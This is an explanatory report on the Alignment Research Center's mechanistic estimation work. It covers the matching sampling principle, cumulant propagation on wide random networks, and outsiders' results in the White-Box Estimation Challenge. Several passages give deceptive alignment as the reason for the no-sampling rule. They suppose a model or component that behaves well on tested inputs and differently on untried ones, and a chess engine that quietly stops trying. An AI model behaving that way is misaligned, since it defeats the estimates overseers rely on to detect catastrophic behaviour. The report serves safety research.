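ARC's *AlgZoo* compares the new standard for explanations with ARC's earlier one, surprise accounting, which counts surprise in bits. One bit is the surprise of guessing a coin flip correctly. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without an explanation, that is as surprising as 1,000 correct guesses in a row, or 1,000 bits. Then suppose someone shows that the answers all follow from two of the network's weights being equal to within one part in 2,048. That coincidence has 11 bits of surprise, but it explains all the answers, so the total falls to 11. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection used to find the network in training.

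In his October 2025 talk, Hilton said that ARC had made some progress with criteria like this, but that it was always confusing to work out why an explanation should have to meet them. The new goal avoids this problem by defining an explanation as whatever an algorithm needs to make a better estimate, and a better estimate of how often a model causes a catastrophe is useful in itself. ARC also thinks the new goal is easier than full understanding, but would still regard meeting it for most of the larger *AlgZoo* models, which have at most 1,408 weights, as a major breakthrough.

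The change seems to have made the daily work more concrete. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, whose author had struggled to turn ELK into experiments, describes arguments at a whiteboard over combinatorics problems. ARC also credits the change for its 2026 results on networks with random weights. The basic algorithm dates from 2022, but according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, trying to beat sampling led to the details that made it accurate.

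### The matching sampling principle

ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that whenever random sampling can estimate an average, some method of reasoning from structure can estimate it at least as well. An architecture M is the design of a network without its weights, and M_θ is the network with weights θ. M_θ takes a string x of n random bits and outputs a number. The first part of M_θ can be a generator that turns these bits into realistic pictures or text, so the setup also covers realistic inputs.

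The tolerance ε sets the amount of computation, which is 1/ε² runs of the network, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs.

Neyman first gave a version that doesn't quite work. For every architecture M there is an estimator G_M, and for every choice of weights θ there is some advice π, at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every ε the estimate meets three conditions:

1. G_M takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
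2. Its error is no worse than the average error of sampling: (G_M(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M_θ(x)].
3. G_M is mechanistic, which means roughly that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

The estimator is chosen before the weights, so it can't contain facts about one particular network. The advice is chosen before the tolerance, so the same advice has to work for every budget.

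ARC keeps the advice short because it wants to learn the advice alongside the weights, and very long advice would slow down every training step. It also believes that short advice is enough, because an object with much more independent structure than its size would be an outrageous coincidence. This belief relies on the no-coincidence principle, which is unproved.

The flaw in this version is that the advice can simply state the answer. If the average output is 0.37, then π can be "0.37", and G_M can read it out. Neyman's fix is to give the network a second input, the context c. G_M sees c, but the advice has to be the same for every c. For a chess-playing network, c might be the starting position and x the random choices during the game. The second condition becomes

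E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

where E_c is an average over random contexts. If c has 100 bits, a list of answers would need more than 10³⁰ entries, far more than would fit in the advice. The advice therefore has to describe something that helps across contexts. The condition covers only the average context because c could encode an arbitrary computer program, and no advice written beforehand could explain all of them.

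Networks with random weights are a simple special case. As ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains, the random weights go into c and θ is empty. No advice is necessary, because training has added no structure that advice would need to describe. Most of the cases ARC has solved are of this kind.

The full principle is far more ambitious, because M could be a universal computer that runs any program for up to a million steps. A single estimator would then have to work for every such program, given advice about as long as the program. Solving this one case would solve all the others, since any network can be written as a program. A related version covers random programs and gives the estimator no advice. Neyman calls this version "arguably bold", because the estimator would have to find whatever structure a program has without help.

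### What "mechanistic" means

Random sampling meets the first two conditions on average, so the principle would be trivial without the third. But the third condition relies on the distinction between deduction and sampling, which Christiano and colleagues could not define formally in 2022, and ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

Neyman explains "mechanistic" with an example. Suppose the advice suggests that a network's average output is 0 and gives no other information. The estimator runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because it has no explanation for why the other inputs would give the same output, whereas random sampling would return 1. ARC holds that if the output is always 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator may return 1 only once it has that explanation.

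According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center's rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general. The rule is this strict because of deceptive alignment. A component, like a whole model, could behave well on the samples and differently on other inputs. The post describes the hope of breaking a network into pieces that are too simple to deceive anyone individually and too independent to deceive anyone together.

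A mechanistic estimator may use randomness. For example, suppose each whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, is scored +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. To estimate the average score, a mechanistic estimator can start by presuming that the two scores are equally common and that the scores of different numbers are unrelated, which gives an estimate of 0. It can then score m numbers chosen at random, add up the scores and divide by 2³⁰. Random sampling does the same but divides by m, because it treats the chosen numbers as representative.

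If the presumption is right, even the starting estimate of 0 will typically be off by only about 0.00003. Sampling would need about a billion samples to do as well. The estimate's accuracy depends on the scores cancelling out about as well as coin flips would. For large ranges, this follows from the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Such presumptions can fail, but ARC claims that when one does, there is an argument that explains the failure and could serve as advice.

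The rule needs an exception for real data, because no one can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice without looking at examples. ARC accepts learning about the inputs from samples because training might have produced a model that fools us, whereas nobody has optimized the world to do so, apart from people who deliberately tamper with training data. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve of known width but unknown centre. An estimator could use samples to estimate the centre, then deduce the network's average output from its weights. In simple cases like this, that is more accurate than running the same samples through the network.

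The lack of a definition makes the general principle hard to test. Hilton said that ARC's researchers can decide nearly every case by asking whether a method ever reasoned inductively, but can't yet state the rule in a form that others could check. A critic who found a problem on which every known method does worse than sampling would still have to show that no mechanistic method could do better, without an agreed definition of "mechanistic". The counterexample that OpenAI's model found was to a stronger form of the principle. The lack of a definition matters much less for particular results. If an algorithm never runs the network, one can prove that it matches sampling without settling the borderline cases.

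AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* invites entries that use sampling, analysis of the weights or a mixture of the two. The challenge ranks all entries under the same limit on computation.

### Why only match sampling?

ARC aims only to match random sampling, even though understanding a network can help a lot. Neyman explains why with a circuit that has 100 input bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple argument such as mean propagation gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. Detecting the difference by random sampling takes about 10,000 runs.

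There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, so if the outputs behaved like independent coin flips, the average would almost never be this far from 0.5. The gap must have an explanation. Several gates may share inputs, for example, which would make them correlated. If the advice includes this fact, the estimator can correct its answer without running the circuit.

Another possibility is that only ten of the input bits affect the output. That leaves 1,024 different cases, and it would be unremarkable for about 502 of them to give 1 instead of the expected 512. The advice lists the ten bits but leaves out the average of 0.49, because its difference from 0.5 is just chance. The estimator finds the average by checking all 1,024 cases.

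Now suppose that it has time for only some of the cases. It checks m of them and guesses one half for each of the rest. If the outputs behave like coin flips, its average squared error is (1,024 − m)/(4 × 1,024²), compared with 1/(4m) for m random samples:

| Runs of the circuit | Random sampling | Checking cases and guessing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 512 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
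| 1,024 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 |

With 512 runs, the estimator's squared error is a quarter of sampling's, its smallest advantage at any budget. The principle allows any constant multiple of the running time, so a factor of four matters little. Neyman expects many networks to have a range of budgets like this, where the estimator can do a large share, but not all, of the runs needed to determine everything that has no explanation. A principle that covers every network and every budget can therefore guarantee only that an estimator matches sampling.

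ARC hopes to do much better on trained networks because they should have far more structure. The earlier example of a catastrophe with three independent conditions shows how large the gain can be. Neyman argues that a mechanistic method that never loses to sampling on any network would have to use whatever structure each network has, and would therefore easily beat sampling on networks with a lot of structure. This is plausible, but it depends on how much of a trained network's behaviour comes from structure. In a discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC wants to capture all the structure a model has learned, but expects the model's behaviour also to contain an exponential amount of unstructured detail, which an estimator could capture only gradually by using more computation. This unstructured detail limits the gain, and nobody has measured how much of it a large model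 has.

### Advice that grows during training

Under the main statement of the principle, good advice only has to exist. Neyman also gives a more useful "train and explain" version. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights T(s), where the seed determines the starting weights and the choice of training examples. For every T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice E(s) in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The conditions on the estimator are the same, except that its error is averaged over seeds as well as contexts.

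Because E has the same seed, it can follow training step by step and record structure as it appears. ARC currently guesses that the record should be a kind of compressed description of the weights. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and updating the advice after each training step as the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder.

If E takes as long as T, training requires twice as much computation. Neyman calls this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". But the formal statement allows any constant multiple, so doubling is only an example.

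The estimator also can't check whether its advice is true. Suppose a training algorithm tries a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That network's high average may be due to luck, with no structure that explains it. E can observe and report this, but it can't give a short proof. Neyman considers this acceptable, since the principle already guarantees accurate estimates when E produces the advice. If the advice had to be checkable, he would allow the estimator to take longer by a factor of the length of θ. Even for the MLP of width 256 with four hidden layers, this would take hundreds of thousands of times more computation, which he doesn't expect to be feasible. So the guarantee holds only if the developers can trust the program that writes the advice.

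### Is avoiding randomness the point?

One reader of Neyman's post objected that "random sampling" is too broad a name for the benchmark, because it also covers methods such as importance sampling, which are often much more accurate than plain sampling. Neyman replied that these methods do better by exploiting structure, which a mechanistic estimator can exploit too. He also argued that the principle nearly implies that mechanistic estimates can match any sampling method. His argument treats a sophisticated sampler, which uses random bits to produce an unbiased estimate, as the network M, with those bits as its input. The sampler's average output is the quantity we want, and its variance is its average squared error. With ε = 1, the principle then implies that a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate in about the same time. Neyman said the argument isn't completely tight, since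 the principle allows a different estimator for each architecture.

This shows how much the principle would imply if it were true, but the evidence from trained language models so far is against it. In ARC's 2024 experiments, importance sampling did better than the method based on activations. When a listener at Hilton's talk suggested that ARC did not yet have the right algorithm, Hilton agreed that ARC had not shown that the principle holds for realistic transformers. He said that a trained model has a lot of structure, and a mechanistic method has to find all of it.

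The same reader also objected that the benefit comes from using structure, whether or not the method also samples. This seems right about efficiency. Even Neyman's example with three conditions estimates the probability of each one by sampling, which ARC's strict rule would forbid, and nearly all of the gain comes from knowing that the conditions are independent. Neyman adds that understanding each condition's structure might save still more. The case for banning sampling is about safety. If a model might be deceptive, one of the sampled conditions could behave differently on inputs that nobody tried. Someone who only wants to estimate an ordinary average with less computation has little reason to follow ARC's rule.

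Another reader asked Christiano what an explanation of a chess engine would look like if people might not be able to read it. He replied that it should predict how often the engine would beat another from a given position, using less computation than playing the games, and that this would require explanations of both engines. He expects this to be about as hard as explaining a language model, apart from the problem of unknown inputs. The estimate of an engine's chances would be lower in positions where it wasn't trying to win, even though the explanation would never state that it had stopped trying, because the estimate has to account for whatever makes trying lead to winning.

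Wu and colleagues use a similar chess example to show how bold the conjecture is. They extend the conjecture to any method of estimation, arguing that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. Christiano goes further in his latest version, writing that ARC believes that, for every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with more computation than those from the best empirical method.

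## What has ARC shown for networks with random weights?

Nearly all the evidence for the matching sampling principle comes from random objects, for which an estimator needs no advice.

### Cutting up space at random

The first problem ARC solved, in 2025, was about half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which here passes through the origin. Each of k random directions v₁, …, v_k in n-dimensional space defines a half-space, which contains the points x whose dot product with that direction (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) is at least zero. The task is to estimate what fraction of space lies in all k half-spaces. ARC notes in *Competing with sampling* that this is the same as estimating how often a layer of k ReLU neurons outputs only zeros on a random input.

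If the cuts were independent, the fraction would be 1/2ᵏ. But random directions are never exactly perpendicular, so the fraction varies from one set of cuts to another, and the estimator must be accurate for the set it receives. Random sampling would test 1/ε² points against every cut, which takes time proportional to kn/ε².

ARC's method instead builds an approximate description of the surviving region, one cut at a time. Let h_t(x) be 1 if x survives the cut by v_t and 0 if not, so the surviving region is where the product h₁h₂…h_k equals 1. The algorithm starts with h₁ and replaces it with the closest polynomial of low degree, measured by average squared difference. It then multiplies that polynomial by h₂, approximates the result in the same way, and continues through h_k. The estimate is the average of the final polynomial, which is easy to calculate exactly.

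Two cuts are enough to see why this works. Let the coordinates of x be independent and normally distributed, which changes nothing because only the direction of x matters. The best approximation of degree 1 to h₁ is 0.5 + 0.399(v₁·x). Multiplying this by h₂ and averaging gives

1/4 + (v₁·v₂)/2π.

If v₁·v₂ is 0.1, the estimate is 0.26592, while the true fraction is 0.26594. Assuming independence would give 0.25. When n is large, two random directions in n-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, with a dot product of around 1/√n, so the terms that a low-degree polynomial misses are tiny.

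ARC sets the polynomial's degree to the largest whole number d for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε². With n = 100 dimensions and a budget of 1/ε² = 10,000 samples, the degree is 2, and with a million samples it is 3. The hard part was speed, because ordinary regression takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴ to find the closest polynomial. ARC reduced this to roughly 1/ε² by building the approximations out of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when the input follows a bell curve. The algorithm is slower than sampling only at extremely fine tolerances, where 1/ε exceeds about 2 to the power √n.

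Small changes to the problem make it much harder. ARC believes it can also handle directions drawn from a bell curve that is shifted and stretched along a single axis. But as of late 2025 it had no general solution for a bell curve of arbitrary shape, or for directions that a learning algorithm has chosen.

### Random formulas and permanents

By late 2025 ARC had also extended the method to a wider class of problems, and it published the details in 2026. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, the Alignment Research Center considers functions of the form

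M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) · … · F(c_k, x),

where c₁, …, c_k are random and the task is to average over x. In the half-space problem, each factor tests one cut. If each factor instead tests one clause of a random logical formula, such as "x₁ or x₅ or not x₉", the average is the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy the whole formula. The permanent of a random matrix also fits. There, x is a random way of choosing one entry from every row and column, and each factor is one of the chosen entries.

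The algorithm again multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies after each step. Information about the product so far is useful only if it affects the final average, and whether it does depends on the factors still to come. The simplification step uses the distribution of those factors, not the factors themselves, to keep the features of the current product that are likely to affect the average most. It averages over the possible remaining factors to get a matrix, then projects the current product onto the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue left out limits the error.

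ARC reports that these methods match or beat random sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on half-spaces and on random formulas with three variables per clause. They are further behind on permanents of matrices whose entries are 0 or 1. Matching sampling is trivial when the entries are +1 or −1, because the permanent is then a sum of n! uncorrelated products, each +1 or −1, which largely cancel. The average product is typically within about 1/√(n!) of zero, so an estimate of zero is more accurate than any feasible amount of sampling.

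The approach needs a lot of symmetry, because otherwise the eigenvectors are hard to find or slow to use. ARC shared its working notes and said a paper might take some time, so these results have had less scrutiny than the one on neural networks.

### Following a bell curve through a network

ARC's most important result so far is the May 2026 paper on wide MLPs. The inputs are n independent, normally distributed numbers, and each weight is random with variance 2/n. The estimator receives the weights of one network and must estimate that network's average output over the random inputs. Most of the theory of wide networks instead averages over random weights for a fixed input. That average doesn't help here because it is zero by symmetry, while a particular network's average output can be well above or below zero.

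The paper's method is a refined form of cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution. The first-order ones are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The algorithm never runs the network on an input. It goes through the layers in order and keeps a list of estimated cumulants:

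1. The cumulants of the inputs are known exactly. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all the others are 0.
2. Each layer of weighted sums changes the cumulants by a simple exact rule. The new means are the same weighted sums of the old means, and a new covariance adds up the old covariances, each multiplied by two weights. A third-order cumulant needs three weights, and so on.
3. Each ReLU layer requires an approximation, because the cumulants of ReLU(z) depend on the whole distribution of z.
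4. After the last layer, the estimated means are the answer.

For the third step, the algorithm replaces the ReLU with a Hermite expansion, a series of polynomials whose opening terms give the best low-degree approximation when z follows a bell curve. If z has mean 0 and variance 1,

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1),

and the next term is of fourth degree. The constant 0.399 is the average output, and 0.5 is the average slope, since the ReLU has slope 1 half the time and slope 0 otherwise. A neuron with a different mean or variance gets its own coefficients. Once the ReLU is a polynomial, the cumulants of the outputs are sums of products of the cumulants of the inputs, and the algorithm keeps the largest terms.

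### A worked example

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and suppose the first layer computes

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.28x₁ + 0.96x₂.

Both sums have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.28. All of this is exact.

Let a₁ and a₂ be the ReLUs of z₁ and z₂. Each has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. To estimate their covariance, the algorithm multiplies the covariance of the inputs by the average slope of each ReLU, which gives 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.07. The true value is 0.076, and the next term of the expansion would account for nearly all of the difference.

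Now suppose a neuron in the second layer computes y = a₁ − a₂ and applies another ReLU. The mean of y is 0, and its estimated variance is 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.07 = 0.542. For a bell curve with mean 0, the average of the ReLU is 0.399 times the standard deviation, so the neuron's estimated average output is 0.399 × √0.542 = 0.294.

The true average is 0.239. Including the covariance helps, since leaving it out would have given 0.329, but averaging about 70 random samples would typically be as accurate. The estimate is off mainly because y does not follow a bell curve. In about 30% of cases both a₁ and a₂ are 0, so y is exactly 0.

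A network this narrow is close to the worst case for the method. In a network of width 256, each sum in the second layer has 256 terms with random weights, so by the central limit theorem it is close to a bell curve whatever the individual terms look like. This is the main reason the method works.

### Which cumulants to keep

Wu and colleagues proved how quickly the departures from a bell curve shrink as the network gets wider. Ignoring constant factors, the cumulants of the weighted sums in a layer are at most about this large:

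| Cumulant | Size | At width 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or variance of one neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of two neurons | 1/√n | 0.06 |
| Third-order cumulant | 1/n | 0.004 |
| Fourth-order, two neurons counted twice each | 1/n | 0.004 |
| Fourth-order, four different neurons | 1/n^1.5 | 0.0002 |

The algorithm therefore has a setting K, the highest order of cumulant it tracks in full. Its mean squared error is of order 1/nᴷ. With K = 1 it tracks little more than the means, and with K = 2 it treats each layer as a bell curve with covariances, as in the worked example. Higher settings add corrections for the shape of the distribution.

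The algorithm needs two adjustments because cumulants that count the same neuron more than once are larger than the others. The first concerns variances, which count one neuron twice and do not shrink with width. If the algorithm used the average slopes for variances too, it would estimate the variance of a₁ as 0.25 instead of 0.341, and a wider network would not reduce that error. It therefore calculates variances separately, from the averages of the ReLU and of its square, and treats similar higher-order cases in the same way. The second adjustment applies when K is odd. The algorithm then also tracks one number that summarizes the largest cumulants of the next order, which for K = 1 is the layer's total variance. In a test without these two adjustments, the error stopped falling as the width grew, and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

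The other major improvement is in speed. A layer of width n has n³ third-order cumulants, one for every ordered triple of neurons, or 16.8 million at width 256. These cumulants have a pattern that allows them to be factorized into about n² numbers. The factorized algorithm gives exactly the same estimates and is faster by a factor of about n at large width. But its running time grows with the square of the depth, so it can be slower than the basic version for very deep networks.

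### The theorem

The main theorem compares the time needed to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Random sampling needs 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, so its time is of order n²/ε². The basic algorithm matches this. The factorized algorithm takes time of order

n/ε²,

which is faster by a factor of n.

The theorem assumes random weights and a fixed depth while the width n grows. The error is an average over random networks, so the estimate may be poor for a few of them. The factor-of-n advantage holds only when ε² is at most of order 1/n², so the estimate must be at least as accurate as one from about n² samples (about 65,000 at width 256). The tolerance also can't shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n, because K would then grow without limit. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes the ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe that it extends to nearly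 all activation functions used in practice, but they have not proved this.

For some tolerances the advantage is larger than a factor of n. With K = 3, the factorized algorithm reaches an error of order 1/n³ in about n³ operations, while sampling needs n³ runs, or about n⁵ operations. The theorem guarantees only a factor of n because K has to be a whole number. A tolerance slightly finer than 1/n² already requires K = 3, so the algorithm takes about n³ operations, while sampling takes about n⁴.

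The theorem concerns the limit of large width and ignores constant factors, so it does not show that the method is useful at any particular width.

### Experiments

The team therefore tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and two to twelve hidden layers. It estimated each network's true average output by running the network on about 17 billion random inputs. It divided every squared error by the variance of a single output, so that random sampling with N samples scores exactly 1/N, and averaged the results over five random networks.

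At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. At some budgets they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the FLOPs. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a factor of 1,000. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly than chance would, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 10 at most. The algorithm's error also fell with width at about the predicted rate. Networks with two other common activation functions, GELU and tanh, gave similar results. For those two functions, the algorithm calculates the Hermite coefficients by evaluating the function at 100 fixed points, which the team concedes is arguably a form of sampling.

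The algorithm's most serious weakness is that its error seems to grow with depth. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The authors conjecture that the error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and the experiments roughly match this. With K = 3, doubling the depth would then multiply the error by eight, whereas the error of sampling does not grow with depth. In narrow networks, a higher K can also make the estimate worse. ARC expects that some method without sampling can avoid the growth with depth, but it had none when the paper appeared, and it soon invited outsiders to improve on its algorithms.

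Counting FLOPs also makes the algorithm look somewhat more efficient than it is in practice. Much of the arithmetic in the team's code is redundant, because the third-order cumulant of neurons 1, 2 and 3 is the same whichever order they are listed in. The team left these repeated operations out of its counts, reasoning that a better implementation would avoid them. On modern graphics chips, the algorithm still ran faster than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but it was often slower on deeper ones. Most of the running time goes to a small share of the operations, which the team wrote in plain Python. This looks fixable, but for now the large savings appear only in the operation counts.

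### Rare outputs

The same method can estimate the probability of a rare event. Wu and colleagues took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU layer with a threshold, so that each neuron in that layer outputs 1 if its weighted sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding 3. They ran the factorized algorithm with K = 3, which used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples.

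For events rarer than about one in 5,700, that much sampling is worse than always guessing zero. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. It did better than all the other methods tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below the one-in-5,700 limit. Beyond that, no method did significantly better than guessing zero.

Two of the other methods in the comparison used the samples to estimate the distribution of each weighted sum, then extrapolated from it. The first used a bell curve with the measured mean and variance, and did better than plain sampling on the rarest events. The second added the measured third cumulant, which captures how lopsided the distribution is, and did better still. Cumulant propagation beat both because it estimated the third cumulants more accurately than 5,695 samples could.

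This is a much better result for ARC than its 2024 experiments on small language models, but the comparison did not include importance sampling, which performed best in 2024. The rare event was also simple, because it only required a weighted sum of many random terms to get unusually large, with no hidden trigger. The experiment shows that, for random networks, ARC's approach can estimate the probability of events far too rare to show up in samples. It doesn't test whether the approach can find a mechanism that a network learned in training and that operates only in rare cases.

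### Training on the estimate

Developers normally use samples to work out which way to adjust a network's weights in training. They could use cumulant propagation instead, because its output is a smooth function of the weights. ARC calls this mechanistic training. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* argues that models trained this way would generalize differently, because the estimate could account for a rare and very harmful event that never appeared in a sample.

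The paper tests the idea on distillation, which means training one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher was a random network of width 16 and the student had width 8, both with four hidden layers. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs. For an output A of the teacher and the matching output B of the student, this is

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

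Every term is a mean, a variance or a covariance, so the algorithm can estimate the loss with K = 2 if it treats the two networks as one larger network in which both halves receive the same input. The team trained two students for 256 steps each, one on this estimate and the other on batches of 36 random inputs, which took a similar amount of computation per step.

The student trained on the estimate learned well, but slightly less efficiently than the one trained on samples. The researchers suggest that sampling errors are random and tend to cancel over many steps, whereas the errors of cumulant propagation are systematic and may add up. They also note that their guarantees apply only to random networks, and the student's weights were no longer random once training began.

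The paper acknowledges that Fischer and colleagues had already trained small networks on similar estimates in 2022, for tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits, though they mostly stopped at covariances. ARC's contribution was to go to higher orders and show how accurate the results are for wide random networks.

It is not known whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on random networks when depth grows with width, or when width is fixed and the tolerance keeps shrinking. ARC expects random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights over and over, to be much harder than MLPs. Repeating a step many times lets a network carry out arbitrary computations, so interesting structure is far more likely to appear by chance. Trained networks have such structure by design, and some of the high-order cumulants that the algorithm drops may become large. ARC hopes that advice recorded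 during training could identify which ones to track.

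## What happened when outsiders tried to improve the estimates?

In late May 2026, three weeks after the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced that cumulant propagation beats random sampling on wide random networks, it opened a public contest to improve on that algorithm. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper, and that ARC was very confident they could be improved a lot. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, so the contest also tested whether estimates made by reading a network's weights beat those made by running it. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

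### The task and the score

Each entry is a program that estimates a random ReLU network's average outputs from its weights, the problem from ARC's paper on wide networks. AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, got its reference answers by running each network on about 15,000 times as many inputs as an entry could process within its compute limit.

A software library counts the FLOPs that each entry uses, so faster hardware gives no advantage. The FLOP budget was larger for larger networks, and in both main phases it was enough for about 65,000 runs of the network. If an entry goes over budget on a network, the grader replaces its estimate for that network with zeros.

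An entry's score is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used, and lower is better. Halving the computation therefore improves the score as much as halving the error, until the share reaches a floor, which entrants in the second phase gave as a tenth. Plain random sampling scores about the same however much computation it uses, because halving the number of runs doubles its squared error.

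A warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 hidden layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) then announced a depth of 32 and $50,000 in prizes, on top of the $100,000 already planned for Phase 2. First place was worth $25,000 in Phase 1 and $50,000 in Phase 2. The organisers rank teams by running each team's chosen entry on new networks.

The main prizes depend only on the score, but ARC also set aside $10,000 and $20,000 for the best algorithmic contribution in each phase, which it awards at its discretion. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC is most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in heavy sampling and finely tuned constants.

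### Phase 1: evenly spread directions

Phase 1 ran from 18 June to 31 July. Its best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The details come from the entrants, most of whom used pseudonyms. One of them collected the published methods in *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey written with the help of a language model. Most of the high scorers published nothing, so the survey leaves out their methods.

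The most successful published approach replaces random inputs with a fixed, evenly spread set. It relies on the fact that doubling an input to these networks exactly doubles the output, because the networks have no constant terms and a ReLU only zeroes negative numbers. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) also uses this property. Because of it, the average output equals the average length of an input, about 15.98 in 256 dimensions, times the average output over inputs of length 1. The first factor is known exactly, so only the average over directions has to be estimated.

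Random directions leave gaps and clusters by chance. On a circle, the six corners of a regular hexagon avoid this and give exactly the right average for any polynomial of degree up to 5. A Kerdock design does the same in 256 dimensions with 66,048 directions. It consists of 129 sets of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, together with their opposites. Any two directions from different sets have a dot product of exactly 1/16 or −1/16, so they are never close together. The design also reduces the computation needed for the first layer, because a fast transform can replace the usual matrix multiplication.

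In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) used these directions and reported a mean squared error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling with the full budget. The entry also used less than two thirds of the budget, so its score was 4.2 times better than plain sampling's.

Rearranging the directions further would help little. Another entrant, kaileh57, proved that for an idealized network of depth 32 and infinite width, no fixed set of that size can do better by more than about 0.02%, even if the directions are weighted unequally. The proof doesn't cover negative weights on the directions or sets that depend on the network. Much further improvement therefore probably requires looking at the network's own weights.

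Some of the leading write-ups sorted neurons into nearly always off, nearly always on, and uncertain, and used most of their computation on the uncertain ones. Team Puffi went further and used ARC's kind of calculation to correct the sampling. It estimated the average activations at layer 9 from the weights and compared them with the averages over its 66,048 directions. The difference indicates the error from that particular set of inputs. The team then estimated how much of that error reaches the last layer and subtracted it. The correction lowered the final error by 17.6% and gave the team the best score of any write-up in the census, about seven times better than plain sampling.

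Using formulas to supply the averages at layer 6, which is realistic, reduced a sampler's error 2.4-fold. A more accurate calculation would help much more. The entrant hyojun_kwon estimated that knowing the exact averages in the second-to-last layer would reduce the error 110-fold.

The top entry on the public leaderboard after the final rescore scored about 35 times better than plain sampling. Its author had not published a method by mid-August, but one experiment suggests where such a gain could come from. Each of the 129 sets of directions gives its own estimate, and the usual method averages them equally. Using the right answers to choose unequal weights for each network cuts the error roughly fivefold, even on outputs not used to choose them. But jamesrahenry reports in *predicting a network without running* (2026) that two teams tried to find the right weights from information an entry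 is allowed to use, and captured only about 1% of the gain.

### Why cumulant methods fell behind

Entries that relied on formulas alone did badly. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* (2026) describes a carefully calibrated one that still scored about 1.5 times worse than plain sampling. Team Puffi also submitted a mechanistic entry based on ARC's algorithm, which scored about 2.5 times worse than plain sampling (*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*). *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports that another team began with covariance propagation, failed to improve on ARC's example, and switched to a modified sampler that scored 23 times better.

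The main problem was that errors accumulated with depth. The approximation at each ReLU layer adds a small error to the estimated averages, and hyojun_kwon found that later layers neither shrink nor enlarge it. The gain from ARC's algorithm with K = 3, which tracks third-order cumulants, fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32, where the algorithm was also unstable. With K = 4, it ran out of memory.

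Team Puffi's measurements roughly agree with ARC's conjecture that the error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is depth and n is width. The error grew as depth to the power 2.7 for K = 3 and 4.1 for K = 4. The team's own mechanistic method reduced the power to 2.2 by rebuilding the fourth-order cumulants in each layer from a few patterns in the covariances, an idea borrowed from cosmology. At depth 32, its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's K = 3 algorithm, but still about eight times the error from evenly spread directions.

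Correcting one part of such a calculation can also make the result less accurate, because errors in different parts partly cancel. When one team replaced its estimated variances with the true ones, its final error grew 8.5-fold. Multiplying the output of covariance propagation by 0.992, however, cuts the error to about a third. Three entrants found nearly the same constant, and nobody has explained it.

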